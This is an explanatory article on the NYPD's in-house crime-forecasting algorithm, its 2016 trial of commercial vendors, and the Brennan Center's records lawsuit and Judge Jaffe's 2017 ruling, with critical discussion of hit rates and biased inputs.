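# The Brennan Center for Justice on predictive policing and its records lawsuit against the New York police

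## How the NYPD's crime forecasts worked, 2013 to 2015

The Brennan Center for Justice is a nonpartisan law and policy institute at New York University School of Law. In June 2016 it asked the New York City Police Department (NYPD), the largest police force in the United States, for records on its crime-forecasting software. According to the Center's page about the case, the department refused, the Center sued that December, and a year later a judge ordered the NYPD to hand over most of what the Center wanted. The forecasts help commanders decide where to send officers, but until the lawsuit New Yorkers knew little about what went into them or how well they performed. Much of what outsiders now know comes from the records the department released under the court's order and from a paper that four NYPD employees published in January 2017.

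Predictive policing uses algorithms and past data to forecast where crime will occur, or who will be involved, so that police can act beforehand. The Brennan Center's *Predictive Policing Explained* (2020) divides the field into two forms. Place-based forecasting, the more common form, identifies locations and times with a high risk of crime. Person-based forecasting identifies individuals likely to commit a crime or be the victim of one. Chicago's police ran a large person-based program, a list of people whom an algorithm rated as likely to shoot someone or be shot, and shelved it in January 2020. The NYPD's system is place-based and ranks small squares of the city, not people.

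Before it had forecasts, the NYPD used hot-spot maps, which analysts sometimes still drew by hand. An NYPD hot-spot map shows the crimes of the past 28 days, and commanders send patrols where the dots cluster. The method is easy to explain to an officer, but it counts a burglary from 27 days ago in full and ignores one from 29 days ago. It also has little data to use when a crime is rare. In the mid-2010s New York had somewhat under 1,200 shootings a year across 77 precincts, an average of little more than one per precinct every 28 days, which is too few to form a cluster.

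To improve on these maps, the department built a forecasting tool that is part of the Domain Awareness System (DAS), a citywide network of sensors, databases and software. DAS, which the department developed with Microsoft, began in 2008 as a counterterrorism project. Officers can use it to look up 911 calls, crime complaints, arrests and warrants, and to see data from license plate readers and gunshot detectors, according to the NYPD's *Domain Awareness System* (2021), a policy the department had to publish under a city law on surveillance technology. The department extended DAS to every precinct in 2013. By April 2016, it had put a mobile version on the smartphones of all 36,000 officers, according to the Brennan Center's *NYPD Predictive Policing Timeline* (2021).

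### How the algorithm scored a place

The 2017 paper, *The New York City Police Department's Domain Awareness System*, is by Evan Levine, Jessica Tisch, Anthony Tasso and Michael Joy. Levine, who trained as an astrophysicist, was the department's assistant commissioner of data analytics and the algorithm's main author. The paper covers six types of crime, each with its own algorithm: shootings, burglaries, robberies, felony assaults, grand larcenies (thefts above a certain value) and grand larcenies of motor vehicles.

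All six work on the same plan. The department lays a grid over each precinct, with boxes 500 feet on a side. For a given type of crime, the software gives every box a score, ranks the boxes, and highlights the ten highest in the precinct. The score is a weighted sum:

S_i = Σ_j w_ij

Here S_i is the score of box i, and w_ij is the weight of record j in that box. A hot-spot map is the special case in which every record from the last 28 days has a weight of 1 and every older record has a weight of 0. The new method therefore differs from the old one only in the weights and in which records the software includes in the sum.

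For shootings, the weight of a record depends on three factors:

w_ij = (age factor) × (season factor) × (type factor)

The age factor shrinks gradually as a record gets older, so last week's shooting counts for more than last spring's. The season factor adjusts for the yearly pattern of shootings by giving a shooting from about this time last year more weight than its age alone would. The type factor depends on the kind of record. The shootings algorithm uses 911 calls about shots fired as well as actual shootings, and it distinguishes calls by what officers found when they arrived. It also uses fields that police fill in about a shooting, such as whether it was related to a gang, a club or a domestic dispute.

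Seven adjustable parameters control how quickly old records lose influence, how strongly the season matters, and how much each kind of record counts. The department's analysts tuned them by computer on 1,196 shootings and then checked the result on a separate set of 673. A formula with this many parameters can fit quirks of the data it was tuned on, so testing it on new data is the only way to tell whether it works more generally.

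The parameter values are not public, so the weights in this example are invented. Suppose Box A has one record, a gang-related shooting 30 days ago, with a weight of 1.12. Box B has a shooting 365 days ago with no label, with a weight of 0.48, and a call 10 days ago about shots fired, which officers confirmed, with a weight of 0.58. Box B's weights add up to a score of 1.06, so Box A ranks above it.

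Suppose the detective on the first case had not recorded the shooting as gang-related. If the label raises a record's weight by about half, the same shooting without it is worth about 0.74, and Box A drops below Box B. If the higher-scoring of the two boxes took tenth place in the precinct, the detective's judgment about motive would determine which block was highlighted and perhaps patrolled. The department describes its inputs as reports of crime, and most of them are, but police infer a shooting's motive and are sometimes wrong.

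The department has described the other inputs as complaints in seven major crime categories, shooting incidents, and 911 calls for shots fired. It maintains that it does not feed arrests or other enforcement data into the forecasts. A separate dispute over whether these inputs are themselves biased came later.

In its 2021 policy on DAS, the NYPD disclosed that it had removed from the draft a statement that DAS does not use artificial intelligence or machine learning, saying that public comments had pointed to a lack of standard definitions. Yet in slides from about 2015, Levine described the tuning of the shootings algorithm as machine learning, and the city's lawyer used the same term for the algorithms in open court in 2017. The model is very small by the standards of current AI, a sum with seven adjustable values, but the department did have a computer set those values.

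At a New York Supreme Court hearing in August 2017, the city's lawyer, Lesley Mbaye, told the judge that the forecasts went mainly to precincts and patrol officers, as one aid in deciding how to deploy (hearing transcript, *Brennan Center for Justice v. New York City Police Department*, 2017). Mbaye compared using the forecasts to the department's practice of putting more officers at big parades because it knows what tends to happen there.

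### What the tests measured

The department judged its algorithms by their hit rate, the share of later crimes that fell inside the highlighted boxes. Analysts took the records up to a certain date, used each method to choose ten boxes per precinct, and measured how much of the following week's crime occurred in them. These are the results for the six types, compared with 28-day hot spots.

| Type of crime | 28-day hot spots | NYPD algorithm | Ratio |
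|---|---|---|---|
| Shootings | 3.7% | 20.4% | 5.5 |
| Burglaries | 3.2% | 7.2% | 2.3 |
| Robberies | 6.3% | 13.4% | 2.1 |
| Felony assaults | 7.5% | 14.9% | 2.0 |
| Grand larcenies of motor vehicles | 3.1% | 5.7% | 1.8 |
| Grand larcenies | 11.2% | 20.2% | 1.8 |

The algorithm beat the old maps on every type of crime, and for shootings it beat them by a wide margin. I would take the ordering as solid, with one caution: the department designed the algorithm, chose the yardstick, ran the test and published the score. -

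The comparison also makes the new method look better than it is where crimes are rare. Ten boxes cover about 0.09 square miles, or about 4.5 percent of a two-square-mile precinct. Boxes picked at random in such a precinct would catch about as large a share of its shootings as the 28-day map caught across the city. With only one or two shootings on the map, most of the ten boxes were bound to be close to guesses. The new method did five times as well as the map, which is a real gain but from a very low baseline.

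The notes and slides that Levine kept, which the department released because of the lawsuit, include tables comparing many versions of the algorithm with many versions of the hot-spot map. Any reading of them is tentative because the scans are poor and the department blacked out the formulas. Plain counts of past crimes, apparently with a longer look-back than 28 days, seem to reach a hit rate of 11.6 percent for shootings and 13.1 percent for robberies. That is about half of the finished algorithm's improvement for shootings and almost everything it achieved for robberies. If this reading is right, the department could have had much of the benefit without the algorithm's weighting, by adding more history to its old maps.

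Levine more or less conceded the point in an interview with INFORMS, a professional society for operations research (*In Case You Missed It*, 2017). Asked what had surprised him, he cited how well traditional methods such as hot-spot policing had held up, and added that the best results came from combining old and new methods.

A hit rate also leaves out the highlighted boxes where the predicted crime doesn't happen. New York had fewer than 1,200 shootings a year, or about 22 in an average week. If a fifth of them fell inside the 770 highlighted boxes, that would be four or five shootings a week, and more than 99 percent of the boxes marked for shootings would have had none. The forecast could still be useful for deciding where to send patrols, but an officer in a highlighted box would have no good reason to expect a shooting there, and even less reason to suspect the people in it.

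The test counted a hit when a crime occurred where the software had predicted one, so the hit rates do not show whether the forecasts reduced crime. To learn that, the department would have had to run a different test, using the forecasts in some places, withholding them in others, and comparing crime in the two.

### When the system began

The same notes help establish when the NYPD started forecasting crime with its own algorithm, for which the Brennan Center has given more than one date. Its timeline puts the development and deployment of the algorithms in 2013, as part of the expansion of DAS, and cites the paper by Levine and his colleagues. The Center had used the same year in a further records request (Brennan Center, 2018). But on the web page where it published the documents, it wrote that the NYPD chose to develop its own algorithm after a trial of three companies' products, which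 ran from April to June 2016. Its lawyer had given the judge the same sequence at the 2017 hearing. In its written reply to the department, as the judge summarized it in the New York Supreme Court's *Brennan Ctr. for Justice v New York City Police Dept* (2017), the Center put the model's first use in 2015.

The algorithm had its basic form by October 2014, a year and a half before the trial of commercial products began, so the account that puts the trial first cannot be right. Levine's notes contain a preliminary test in which he used complaints from May 2014 to pick boxes and then checked them against the first week of June. That test covered only grand larcenies, robberies and burglaries, and it picked ten boxes for the whole city instead of ten per precinct. Another page lists three time-weighting functions "as of 10/20/2014": one for grand larceny and robbery, one for burglaries, shootings,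 murder and rape, and one for felony assaults and car theft.

Slides dated July 14, 2015 include the hit rates later published in the paper for the five crimes other than shootings. They also list the department's objections to commercial products: the products were not designed for a city of tall buildings, they covered only some crimes, they required the NYPD to send data off-site, and commanders would not find a "black-box" algorithm compelling. That month, Security Magazine's *NYPD Testing Crime-Forecast Software* (2015) quoted a department document on its experiments with "custom-built algorithms" that predicted crime better than hot-spot analysis.

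Further slides, undated but with results up to March 30, 2015, compare two versions of the shootings algorithm. The first, in production at the time according to the slides, weighted shootings only by how long ago they happened and had a hit rate of 14.7 percent. Senior officers who had seen this version asked for better forecasts of shootings. The second, a test version, then added the season, the motive fields, the 911 calls and the automatic tuning, and had a hit rate of 20.0 percent. It is recognizably the version in the 2017 paper.

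The 2013 date comes from the paper and is harder to confirm. The earliest test in the notes uses data from 2014 and is labeled a preliminary analysis of version 1.0. The department may have had an earlier tool that does not appear in the released records, or the paper's date may refer to the rollout of DAS, with the forecasts following a year or so later. At a minimum, the NYPD had a working algorithm by October 2014 and was using one in production at some point in 2015. It already had its own system when it invited the companies to compete in 2016, and it kept that system after the trial.

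## Palantir, PredPol and the other companies, 2012 to 2016

The Brennan Center's records request of June 2016 was mostly about the software company Palantir Technologies. The center's *Freedom of Information Law Request* (2016) lists five purchase orders to Palantir, dated from January 2012 to August 2014 and totaling $2,514,319. The orders covered unspecified licenses and Palantir Gotham, a platform that lets investigators search records from many sources at once. Palantir's version for police also had a feature that suggested areas where crimes were likely to occur.

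The Center suspected that the NYPD was using this feature, which was a fair reason to ask. But the orders show only that the city bought a platform, not which parts of it anyone used. They also list the buyer as the City of New York, not the police. The city's Department of Finance had a Palantir contract too, so the total may include software that the NYPD never had.

The NYPD's *Verified Answer* (2017), its formal response to the lawsuit in April 2017, admitted that the city had bought Palantir products but denied that the department had bought or used forecasting products from Palantir or any other company. Taken literally, the denial is hard to reconcile with the facts that the NYPD was a Palantir customer and that Palantir's police software could make forecasts. The department most likely meant that it used the software for other things.

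Press reports from that summer support this reading. In June 2017, BuzzFeed News' *There's A Fight Brewing Between The NYPD And Silicon Valley's Palantir* described software that took in arrest records, license plate reads and parking tickets and graphed the connections among crimes and people. According to an internal Palantir email, the police used the company's analysis in late 2014 to plan the sting that put the rapper Bobby Shmurda in jail. That analysis supported an investigation and did not forecast where crime would occur. Linking records about named people raises its own, arguably worse, privacy problems, but it does not show how the NYPD decided where to send patrols.

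By then the NYPD was leaving Palantir for Cobalt, a system it had built from IBM products and its own software. The two sides disagreed over who could keep the analysis. The department wanted it in a form that Cobalt could read. People familiar with the dispute told BuzzFeed News that Palantir first declined to supply a translation key, then sent a readable file that, according to the NYPD, held only the department's original data. Palantir said that customers could always get their data and analysis in an open format.

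Emily Hockett, a research intern at the Brennan Center, and Michael Price wrote about the dispute in *Palantir Contract Dispute Exposes NYPD's Lack of Transparency*, published by Just Security. They pointed out that New Yorkers had learned more from it than from years of records requests. They also estimated that the department might have paid Palantir $17.5 million over five years, seven times the amount in the purchase orders. They got this figure by multiplying the $3.5 million a year given in an internal Palantir email by five. But the email described a contract due to be signed in late 2014, so that rate may not apply to earlier years. At $3.5 million a year, the two and a half years to mid-2017 would have cost about $9 million.

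### How the NYPD set up its test of vendors

The companies that offered the NYPD crime forecasts were PredPol, of Santa Cruz, California; Azavea, the Philadelphia maker of HunchLab; and KeyStats, a small data analytics company in Bronxville, just north of New York City.

The Brennan Center's timeline lists a nondisclosure agreement from Azavea on January 6, 2015, as the first contact, but the year is probably a typing error. An Azavea agreement reproduced in The Intercept's *NYPD "Predictive Policing" Documents Released in Brennan Center Lawsuit* (2018) has "6 January 2015" at the top, but the company's president dated his signature January 6, 2016, and the timeline also lists an Azavea agreement on that later date. The earliest contact with a firm date is April 16, 2015, when Azavea proposed a 24-month pilot in three precincts. Around the same month, PredPol and the NYPD drew up an agreement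 for a free trial, described in it as a "gift".

An NYPD spokeswoman confirmed the HunchLab pilot that summer, Security Magazine reported, but the department then opened the project to other companies. It placed a notice in the City Record, the city's official journal, on June 29. KeyStats wrote in July, asking to join as a subcontractor and contrasting its racially diverse staff with Azavea's "homogeneous workforce". In September the NYPD invited KeyStats to compete on its own.

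The invitations required each company to take part at no cost to the NYPD, sign nondisclosure agreements with non-negotiable terms, and list the data it needed. Taking part did not guarantee a contract. The agreement Azavea signed made even the project's existence "strictly confidential", although the department had advertised the project three months earlier. That agreement imposed duties only on the company, which matters because the NYPD later cited the nondisclosure agreements in the lawsuit as a reason for keeping the companies' results secret.

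Azavea tried to make the test statistically sound before it began. *Accuracy evaluation project questions* (Heffner and Williamson, 2015) is a set of emails from September 2015 in which Jeremy Heffner, Azavea's product manager for HunchLab, and Douglas Williamson, the NYPD's director of operations research, worked through a draft agreement. Heffner wanted every system to flag the same share of land, because otherwise a vendor can choose the share that gives it the best score. He also added a clause that barred the police from acting on the forecasts during the test. If officers deter a burglary on a flagged block, a correct forecast counts as a miss. Williamson accepted the draft with two changes, requiring the test to cover the whole city and the forecasts to be broken down by shift.

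Heffner also warned that small numbers of crimes would make the results hard to interpret. Suppose one model predicts 15 percent of a month's burglaries and another predicts 10 percent. With 1,000 burglaries, the 90 percent confidence intervals (the ranges of hit rates that fit the data reasonably well) are 13.3 to 17.0 percent for the first model and 8.6 to 11.7 percent for the second, so the first is clearly better. With 100 burglaries, the intervals are 9.8 to 21.6 percent and 5.9 to 15.7 percent. Because these overlap, it would be unclear which model was better.

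The NYPD settled the rules in February 2016. For each of the 77 precincts, each of three daily shifts (the NYPD calls them platoons) and each type of crime, a company had to name five boxes measuring 300 by 300 feet. There were seven types of crime, so the daily total was:

77 precincts × 3 shifts × 7 crime types × 5 boxes = 8,085 boxes

A second set of forecasts had to cover the riskiest 1 percent of land in each of the city's eight patrol boroughs, which added 20,685 boxes. All the forecasts were due by 6 a.m.

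The rules required each company to name 1,155 precinct boxes a day for shootings, even though only about three shootings happened a day in the whole city. The test lasted about 40 days, long enough for roughly 125 shootings, which is close to Heffner's example of a sample too small to distinguish between two models. The numbers of burglaries and larcenies were large enough to be useful.

The companies' hit rates would also not be comparable with those the NYPD published for its own algorithm. Five 300-foot boxes cover less than a fifth of the area of the ten 500-foot boxes in the department's system, and the companies had to predict the correct shift, while the department's test allowed a week. A company's product could therefore have a much lower hit rate than the department's algorithm and still forecast better.

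### PredPol's objections and withdrawal

In February 2016, Claudia Castro of the NYPD's contracts office and Randy Smith, PredPol's director of eastern sales, discussed the pilot's rules by email (Castro and Smith 2016, *PREDICTIVE POLICING PILOT DEMONSTRATION PROJECT*). Smith warned that PredPol's boxes might not line up with the department's grid and asked whether the NYPD could still score them. On March 18 the company objected to using the department's grid. It would keep the same box size, precincts, crime types and shifts, but it wanted to lay its own grid. The NYPD refused because it wanted all vendors "evaluated equally".

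PredPol's argument had merit. If several robberies happen around a street corner where four boxes meet, a fixed grid splits them among the four, while a company that placed its own box could catch them all. Such a box is easy to score, since a crime falls either inside or outside it. The department could have kept the contest fair by letting every company place its own boxes and holding the area equal, as Heffner had suggested. But the companies had already had the rules for weeks, and a change for PredPol alone would have given it an advantage.

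On April 27 PredPol complained again, this time saying that the fixed grid forced it to make forecasts for boxes where the chance of a crime was effectively zero. The number of boxes required seems a more likely cause than the position of the grid lines, because a company had to name five boxes for shootings in every precinct on every shift, even in precincts that might go months without a shooting.

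KeyStats also had difficulties. In March it told the NYPD that the data had no code for shootings and that several map files would not open. When the department asked for weekly forecasts in addition to the daily ones, KeyStats refused, saying this "literally doubles the scope of work".

PredPol's deliveries in April were poor. In another email thread, *IMPORTANT PREDICTIVE POLICING DEMO TRIAL EVALUATION*, Smith and Castro (2016) discussed missing forecasts for a week. On April 20, Castro reported that PredPol had sent 385 precinct boxes for a day instead of 8,085. That is exactly enough for one type of crime on one shift, and Smith explained that it was a sample to check the format. On April 25, the official start date in the emails, PredPol sent 895 precinct boxes and put the wrong date on one of the shifts. It sent a corrected set that evening, but the next day Castro found too few shooting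 forecasts, or none, in almost every precinct. Smith had said that some files would still fall short, "most typically with Shootings".

The NYPD also sent PredPol faulty files. On April 22, PredPol's developers asked Smith to tell the department that two of "their data files" contained an error message and no data. The Center's timeline lists error messages among the faults in PredPol's forecasts, but the only one mentioned in this thread was in the NYPD's files.

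On May 17 PredPol withdrew. Its new chief executive, Brian MacDonald, wrote that working with the NYPD was no longer a "strategic fit" and that the company wanted to concentrate on its existing customers. He gave no other reason. Two months of argument over the rules, without pay or any promise of a contract, may have led the company to withdraw.

The test began on April 25, according to the emails, or April 28, according to the NYPD's presentation on the results, and ended on June 6. It therefore lasted at most 43 days, short of the planned minimum of 45. PredPol took part for about three weeks. The NYPD later told the court that each vendor had emailed forecasts daily during a 45-day trial and that the department had chosen none of the vendors. It did not mention that PredPol had left early.

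The department summarized the results in slides, which it told the court were a draft it never finalized. The Center eventually obtained the slides, but its timeline and its chart of the vendors give no hit rates for any company. They therefore don't show how the three products ranked, and neither does the NYPD's decision to keep its own algorithm, since cost and control also favored an in-house system.

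### What data the products used

The companies disagreed about how much data a forecasting system needs. The Brennan Center's *NYPD Predictive Policing Third Party Vendors*, a chart based on the companies' answers to the department, lists the data each company asked for.

| Product | Main data requested from the NYPD | Additional data |
|---|---|---|
| PredPol | Type, time and place of each crime, leaving out sexual offenses and crimes against minors | None listed |
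| HunchLab | At least five years of crime complaints, with type, time and place | Optional: where to find schools, subway entrances and hospitals; clinics for mental health and methadone treatment; pawn shops, laundries, restaurants and premises with a liquor license |
| KeyStats | Three years of crimes; counts of stop-and-frisk encounters; numbers of people on parole and probation, by past offense; patrol budgets; special events | Planned: census data on income, poverty, public assistance, place of birth, education, household type and household language |

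PredPol's method relied on the way crimes cluster. *PredPol is not a Black Box*, a set of slides for the NYPD by P. Jeffrey Brantingham, an anthropologist at the University of California, Los Angeles, and a co-founder of the company, summarizes the method as "event data + math". The slides list repeat victimization and near-repeats among the patterns it used. After a burglary, the same house and its neighbors are at higher risk for some weeks. Brantingham stressed that the product did not profile individuals. The slides cite the London borough of Lewisham as evidence of accuracy. In early 2015, 6.6 percent of crimes there occurred in boxes covering 1.2 percent of the land. That is five and a half times the share expected for randomly placed boxes, though the figures are the company's own.

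HunchLab combined similar patterns with features of the place. For each square and shift it produced an expected number of crimes, and Azavea's *NYPD Predictive Policing Questionnaire Response* was frank about how small the numbers were. Its example is an expected count of 0.05 burglaries. Under the Poisson distribution that HunchLab used, which describes counts of independent events, the chance of at least one burglary is:

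1 − e^(−0.05) ≈ 0.049

Even in that square, there would be no burglary about 95 percent of the time. Azavea argued that the useful question was which of two places had the higher risk, not whether a crime would happen.

Azavea also argued for using more than crime records, because when police prevent crimes in the places a forecast flags, those places look safer in the data than they are, and forecasts based only on past crimes then underestimate their risk. Critics of predictive policing usually fear the opposite error, a feedback loop in which extra patrols record extra crime. Azavea's remedy was to include stable features such as bars and transit stops. But its list of possible inputs went well beyond the places in the Center's chart, to socioeconomic indicators and the concentration of known offenders, and Heffner also suggested arrest data. The records do not show which of these HunchLab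 used in New York.

KeyStats's list is the most troubling of the three. A stop-and-frisk count records where officers chose to stop people, whether or not anyone had committed a crime. A model that treats this count as a sign of danger would send officers back to the places where they already stop the most people. Census data on public assistance or limited English could raise a neighborhood's score because of who lives there, even if crime there had not changed.

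The NYPD encouraged the companies to use data other than its own records. In September 2015 it told PredPol that vendors "can (and probably should) include other data", and gave census data as an example. Williamson offered Azavea the locations of liquor licenses, supermarkets and hospitals. The department said its own algorithm used no such data.

Azavea could also answer some of the objections in the NYPD's July 2015 slides. For a city of tall buildings, HunchLab could model street-level burglaries separately from those on upper floors, and a department could choose how much weight to give each type of crime. Azavea could not answer the objection about sending data off-site, because HunchLab ran on Amazon's servers.

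### What became of the products

Azavea sold HunchLab in 2018 to ShotSpotter, a company known for its gunshot detectors. ShotSpotter later renamed itself SoundThinking and sold the software as ResourceRouter. PredPol became Geolitica in 2021 and closed at the end of 2023, after SoundThinking had hired its engineers. The Brennan Center found no public record of any police department using KeyStats's forecasts.

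## The records request and the lawsuit, 2016 to 2019

New York's Freedom of Information Law (FOIL) presumes that government records are open to the public. An agency can withhold a record only if the record fits an exemption listed in the law, and the agency must give a specific reason why the exemption applies. If only part of a document is exempt, the agency should black out that part and release the rest. A requester who is refused first appeals within the agency. If that fails, the requester can bring an Article 78 proceeding, a lawsuit in which a judge reviews the agency's decision. It begins in the New York Supreme Court, which despite its name is a trial court. In most Article 78 cases the judge asks only whether the agency acted arbitrarily, but in a FOIL case the agency must meet a harder test by proving that the exemption applies.

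### Two denials

Rachel Levinson-Waldman, a senior counsel at the Brennan Center, sent the NYPD a nine-part records request on June 14, 2016. She asked for purchase agreements, nondisclosure agreements, communications with vendors and federal agencies, policies on the use of forecasts, and any audits. She also asked what data the software used, how it weighted that data and turned it into forecasts, and how the police had used the results. Most parts of the request referred to "Palantir Gotham or other predictive policing products", apparently because the Brennan Center did not yet know that the NYPD had written its own algorithm. Its lawyers later complained that the department had read some parts as covering only the vendors.

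The department wrote on June 27 that its search and review would take about ninety days. Two days later it denied the entire request, according to the dates in its answer to the lawsuit. Its only explanation was that the records "would reveal non-routine techniques and procedures". Mbaye, the city's lawyer, later told the judge that the department had located the records only once the case was in court, which means it claimed the exemption before it had found them.

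In the Brennan Center's *Appeal of Denial of FOIL Request*, dated July 29, 2016, Levinson-Waldman objected that the police had quoted a clause of the law without giving a reason for the denial. She also argued that the clause did not apply. Under *Fink v. Lefkowitz*, a 1979 ruling by the state's highest court, a sign that a technique is non-routine is that revealing it would probably let offenders evade detection by changing their behavior. She argued that forecasts deal with crimes people report anyway, that an algorithm could adapt to new behavior, and that anyone who avoided detection by giving up crime would benefit the public. The last argument is weak, because a burglar who knew which blocks the police were watching could go to other blocks.

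The department rejected the appeal on August 15 and cited four new exemptions, for computer security, trade secrets, internal opinions and confidential information. According to the Brennan Center's timeline, the department also repeated its original ground, but the department's account lists only the new ones.

The Center filed its petition on December 15, 2016, according to the New York Supreme Court. But the Brennan Center's page about the case gives the date as December 20, and The Intercept's *Transparency Advocates Win Release of NYPD “Predictive Policing” Documents* gives it as August 30, 2017, which was the day of the oral argument.

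### The arguments in court

The NYPD filed its answer on April 7, 2017, and released about 550 pages with it. These included its agreements with the three vendors, heavily redacted emails, privacy guidelines from 2009 and the published paper on the Domain Awareness System. The department certified that it had found no audits and asked the judge to dismiss the case as moot. It still withheld Levine's notes on the algorithm, many of the vendors' emails and everything about how the vendors' products had performed.

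In its *Respondents’ Memorandum of Law in Support of the Verified Answer* (2017), the NYPD mainly argued that anyone with the algorithm's weights or code could reproduce its forecasts from public crime data. Criminals could then avoid the highlighted places, it said, and people who wanted to attack officers would know where to find them. The city's lawyers relied on *Grabell v. NYPD*, in which an appeals court had let the department conceal the locations where it used X-ray vans because terrorists could use them to work out where the vans were not.

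This argument had problems. In the same brief, the lawyers wrote that the algorithms depended on data in the NYPD's own databases. To forecast shootings, an outsider would need prompt access to the motive detectives had recorded for each one and the outcome of each 911 call. The forecasts were only one aid to commanders, so even a perfect copy would not have revealed the patrol schedule. Because the general formula was already public, the weights were the main secret still worth protecting.

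For its argument about the vendors, the NYPD relied on Williamson, who had run the test. He swore that forecasting companies competed fiercely, that they had expected the department to keep their results confidential, and that publicity would discourage other companies from demonstrating their products.

In its reply of May 17, the Center dropped its requests for the algorithm, the code, vendor agreements, nondisclosure agreements and federal communications. It asked instead for the forecasts and their input data, from the model's first use in 2015 until six months before the judge's ruling. This was a reasonable compromise, because old forecasts would let outsiders see which neighborhoods the software had singled out and how often it had been right, but would reveal little about where officers would be next week.

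Old inputs and outputs together might have revealed more than the Center's lawyers admitted. Someone with several years of crime records and the matching forecasts could probably have estimated the secret parameters in the shootings formula. Mbaye made a similar point at the oral argument, when she warned that one of the algorithms was already public and that releasing the data too would create the danger the department feared.

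Ellison Merkel, who argued for the Center, gave the judge an example of why the forecasts mattered. In the example, an algorithm predicts a car theft, and officers sent to the area see two women looking into a car. They stop the women and find that one has drugs and the other has an outstanding warrant. Merkel asked whether the officers would have stopped them without the forecast. Mbaye replied that any officer could find such behavior suspicious, and that a court would decide later whether the stop was lawful.

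The New York Supreme Court (2017) transcript also contains an early hint that the department had not kept its old forecasts. Both lawyers described the algorithm as constantly learning. Merkel concluded from this that data six months old were harmless. Mbaye argued that they were useless, because the algorithm had changed since 2015 and running the 2017 version on old data would not show what the earlier one had predicted. That objection makes sense only if someone would have to recalculate the old forecasts, but Mbaye did not tell the judge that the department had failed to keep them. When the judge asked whether irrelevance was an exemption under FOIL, Mbaye conceded that it was not.

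### Judge Jaffe's decision

Judge Barbara Jaffe ruled on December 22, 2017, though the Center sometimes uses December 27, the date the clerk filed the decision. A court reviewing a FOIL denial is limited to the grounds the agency gave at the time, so Jaffe considered only the exemptions the NYPD had cited in its two letters of 2016. This excluded one of the department's most serious arguments, which relied on FOIL's exemption for records that could endanger someone's life or safety. The NYPD had first invoked that exemption in court, so Jaffe never decided whether the forecasts put officers at risk.

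The department had to prove either that the vendors' material was a trade secret or that releasing it would substantially injure a vendor's competitive position. To identify a trade secret, a court considers how widely the information is known, how carefully the company guards it, what it is worth, what it cost to develop, and how easily others could copy it. Williamson had offered no facts on these points beyond the nondisclosure agreements. Jaffe found nothing in his job to suggest that he knew the market for forecasting software, and treated his statements about it as hearsay. The agreements did not prove that disclosure would hurt anyone, and she called his fear of losing future vendors "fatally speculative".

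Sworn statements from the companies might have supplied the missing evidence, but the department had not submitted any. Its legal argument was stronger. Under the precedent it cited, *Encore College Bookstores*, an agency need only show actual competition and a likelihood of substantial injury, and a bad result with the country's largest police force could plausibly have cost a vendor sales. But a hit rate would not have helped a rival build anything, unlike the booklist in *Encore*, which a rival could have used without paying to compile it.

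**Internal deliberations.** Agencies may withhold internal opinions and recommendations so that staff can speak freely, but FOIL does not protect "statistical or factual tabulations or data" in this way. The NYPD had emphasized that its slides on the vendors' results were an unfinished draft, but a table of hit rates is a statistical tabulation even in a draft. Jaffe could not tell from the description how much of the material was opinion, so she ordered an in camera review, a private inspection by the judge.

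To withhold records on computer security grounds, the NYPD had to show that disclosure would jeopardize the security of its computer systems. Its lawyers had compared the algorithm to an IP address, which an attacker can use to find a system. The comparison is poor, since knowing how much weight the algorithm gives a burglary does not help anyone break into a server. Jaffe rejected the claim for both the past forecasts and Levine's notes because the department had offered no expert evidence of how a breach could occur.

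The exemption for investigative techniques had been the department's original ground for withholding the records and was probably its best one. To use it, the NYPD had to show that the records described non-routine methods, and the main test was how likely their release was to lead to evasion. Levine's affidavit addressed that question for the weights and the code, but the Center had stopped asking for the code, and the department had little to say about forecasts that were at least six months old. Jaffe listed this exemption and computer security under one heading but explained her reasoning only on computer security. The order to release Levine's notes therefore rests on an incomplete explanation, as the city soon pointed out.

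The Center lost on the input data. Merkel argued that the original request had covered the data by asking for records about what data the software used. Jaffe held that the Center had first asked for the data itself in its reply, too late for the NYPD to respond properly, and would have to file a new request. Her reading is defensible, because a list of data sources is different from the data. Still, the Center had narrowed its request to meet objections that it had first seen in detail four months after suing.

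The decision left the parties with these instructions:

| Records | Ruling |
|---|---|
| Emails with the vendors | Release, blacking out only Social Security and telephone numbers |
| Levine's notes | Release |
| Past forecasts, from first use to June 22, 2017 | Release, without sensitive details such as server locations or encryption |
| Summary of the vendors' test results | Give to the judge for in camera review |
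| Input data | Denied |
| Records in the Counterterrorism Bureau | Search, then report the result in an affidavit |

### Sixteen months to comply

The NYPD had 45 days from notice of the decision, or until about February 19, 2018, to release the records. On February 5 both sides asked Jaffe to reconsider.

In *Affidavit in Support of Motion for Leave to Reargue*, Mbaye (2018) fairly objected to the missing explanation about investigative techniques. Her other objections were less convincing. She wrote that Jaffe had not discussed whether disclosure would injure the vendors, although Jaffe had discussed it briefly. She also accused Jaffe of inventing a time limit to rescue a vague request for past forecasts, but the Center had proposed that limit in its reply and again at the hearing. Mbaye argued that producing the forecasts might be too burdensome, but again did not say that most of them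 no longer existed.

The Brennan Center complained that the department had not searched for everything the Center requested. The Center had asked for records on the "utilization, testing, or evaluation" of forecasting products, but the department searched only for records of testing and evaluation. When the department described its search, it quoted the request with an ellipsis in place of "utilization." In the *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Limited Reargument* (2018), the Center's lawyers asked for a search for records of how often the police had used the forecasts, for which crimes, and with what results in court.

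Jaffe denied both motions on July 5. The Center did not get the search it had requested, which helps explain why the released records contain much more about how the NYPD built and tested its algorithm than about how officers used it. Later that month, Jaffe rejected the department's remaining exemption claims and ordered it to release more documents. These probably included the vendor results she had inspected, since the Center later obtained the slides.

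An amended decision in May had again ordered the NYPD to search its Counterterrorism Bureau. Mbaye had called this pointless, arguing that terrorism is unpredictable and the algorithms covered only ordinary crimes. Daniel Magee of the bureau searched on July 12 for terms including "predictive policing" and the names of the three vendors, and later swore that he had found nothing. This is surprising because, according to the Brennan Center's timeline, the bureau had a seat on the NYPD's Predictive Policing Committee, which helped set the rules for the vendor test in 2016. Its representative may have left the paperwork to other units, but one would expect at least a few emails.

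The Center gives two accounts of when the records arrived. Its case page and its chart of the vendors date the start of production to November 2018. Its timeline lists the NYPD as "finally" producing documents on March 1, 2019, when 1,397 disorganized pages arrived. The accounts are compatible if the department released the records in batches and the timeline lists only the large one. Neither counts the roughly 550 pages from April 2017 as the start. The case page lists a total of about 2,600 pages and dates the end of production to April 2019, almost three years after the request.

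The December 2017 order did not mention any redactions to Levine's notes, but the department blacked out the formulas in them. By then the Center had given up its claim to the algorithm, which may be why the formulas stayed secret.

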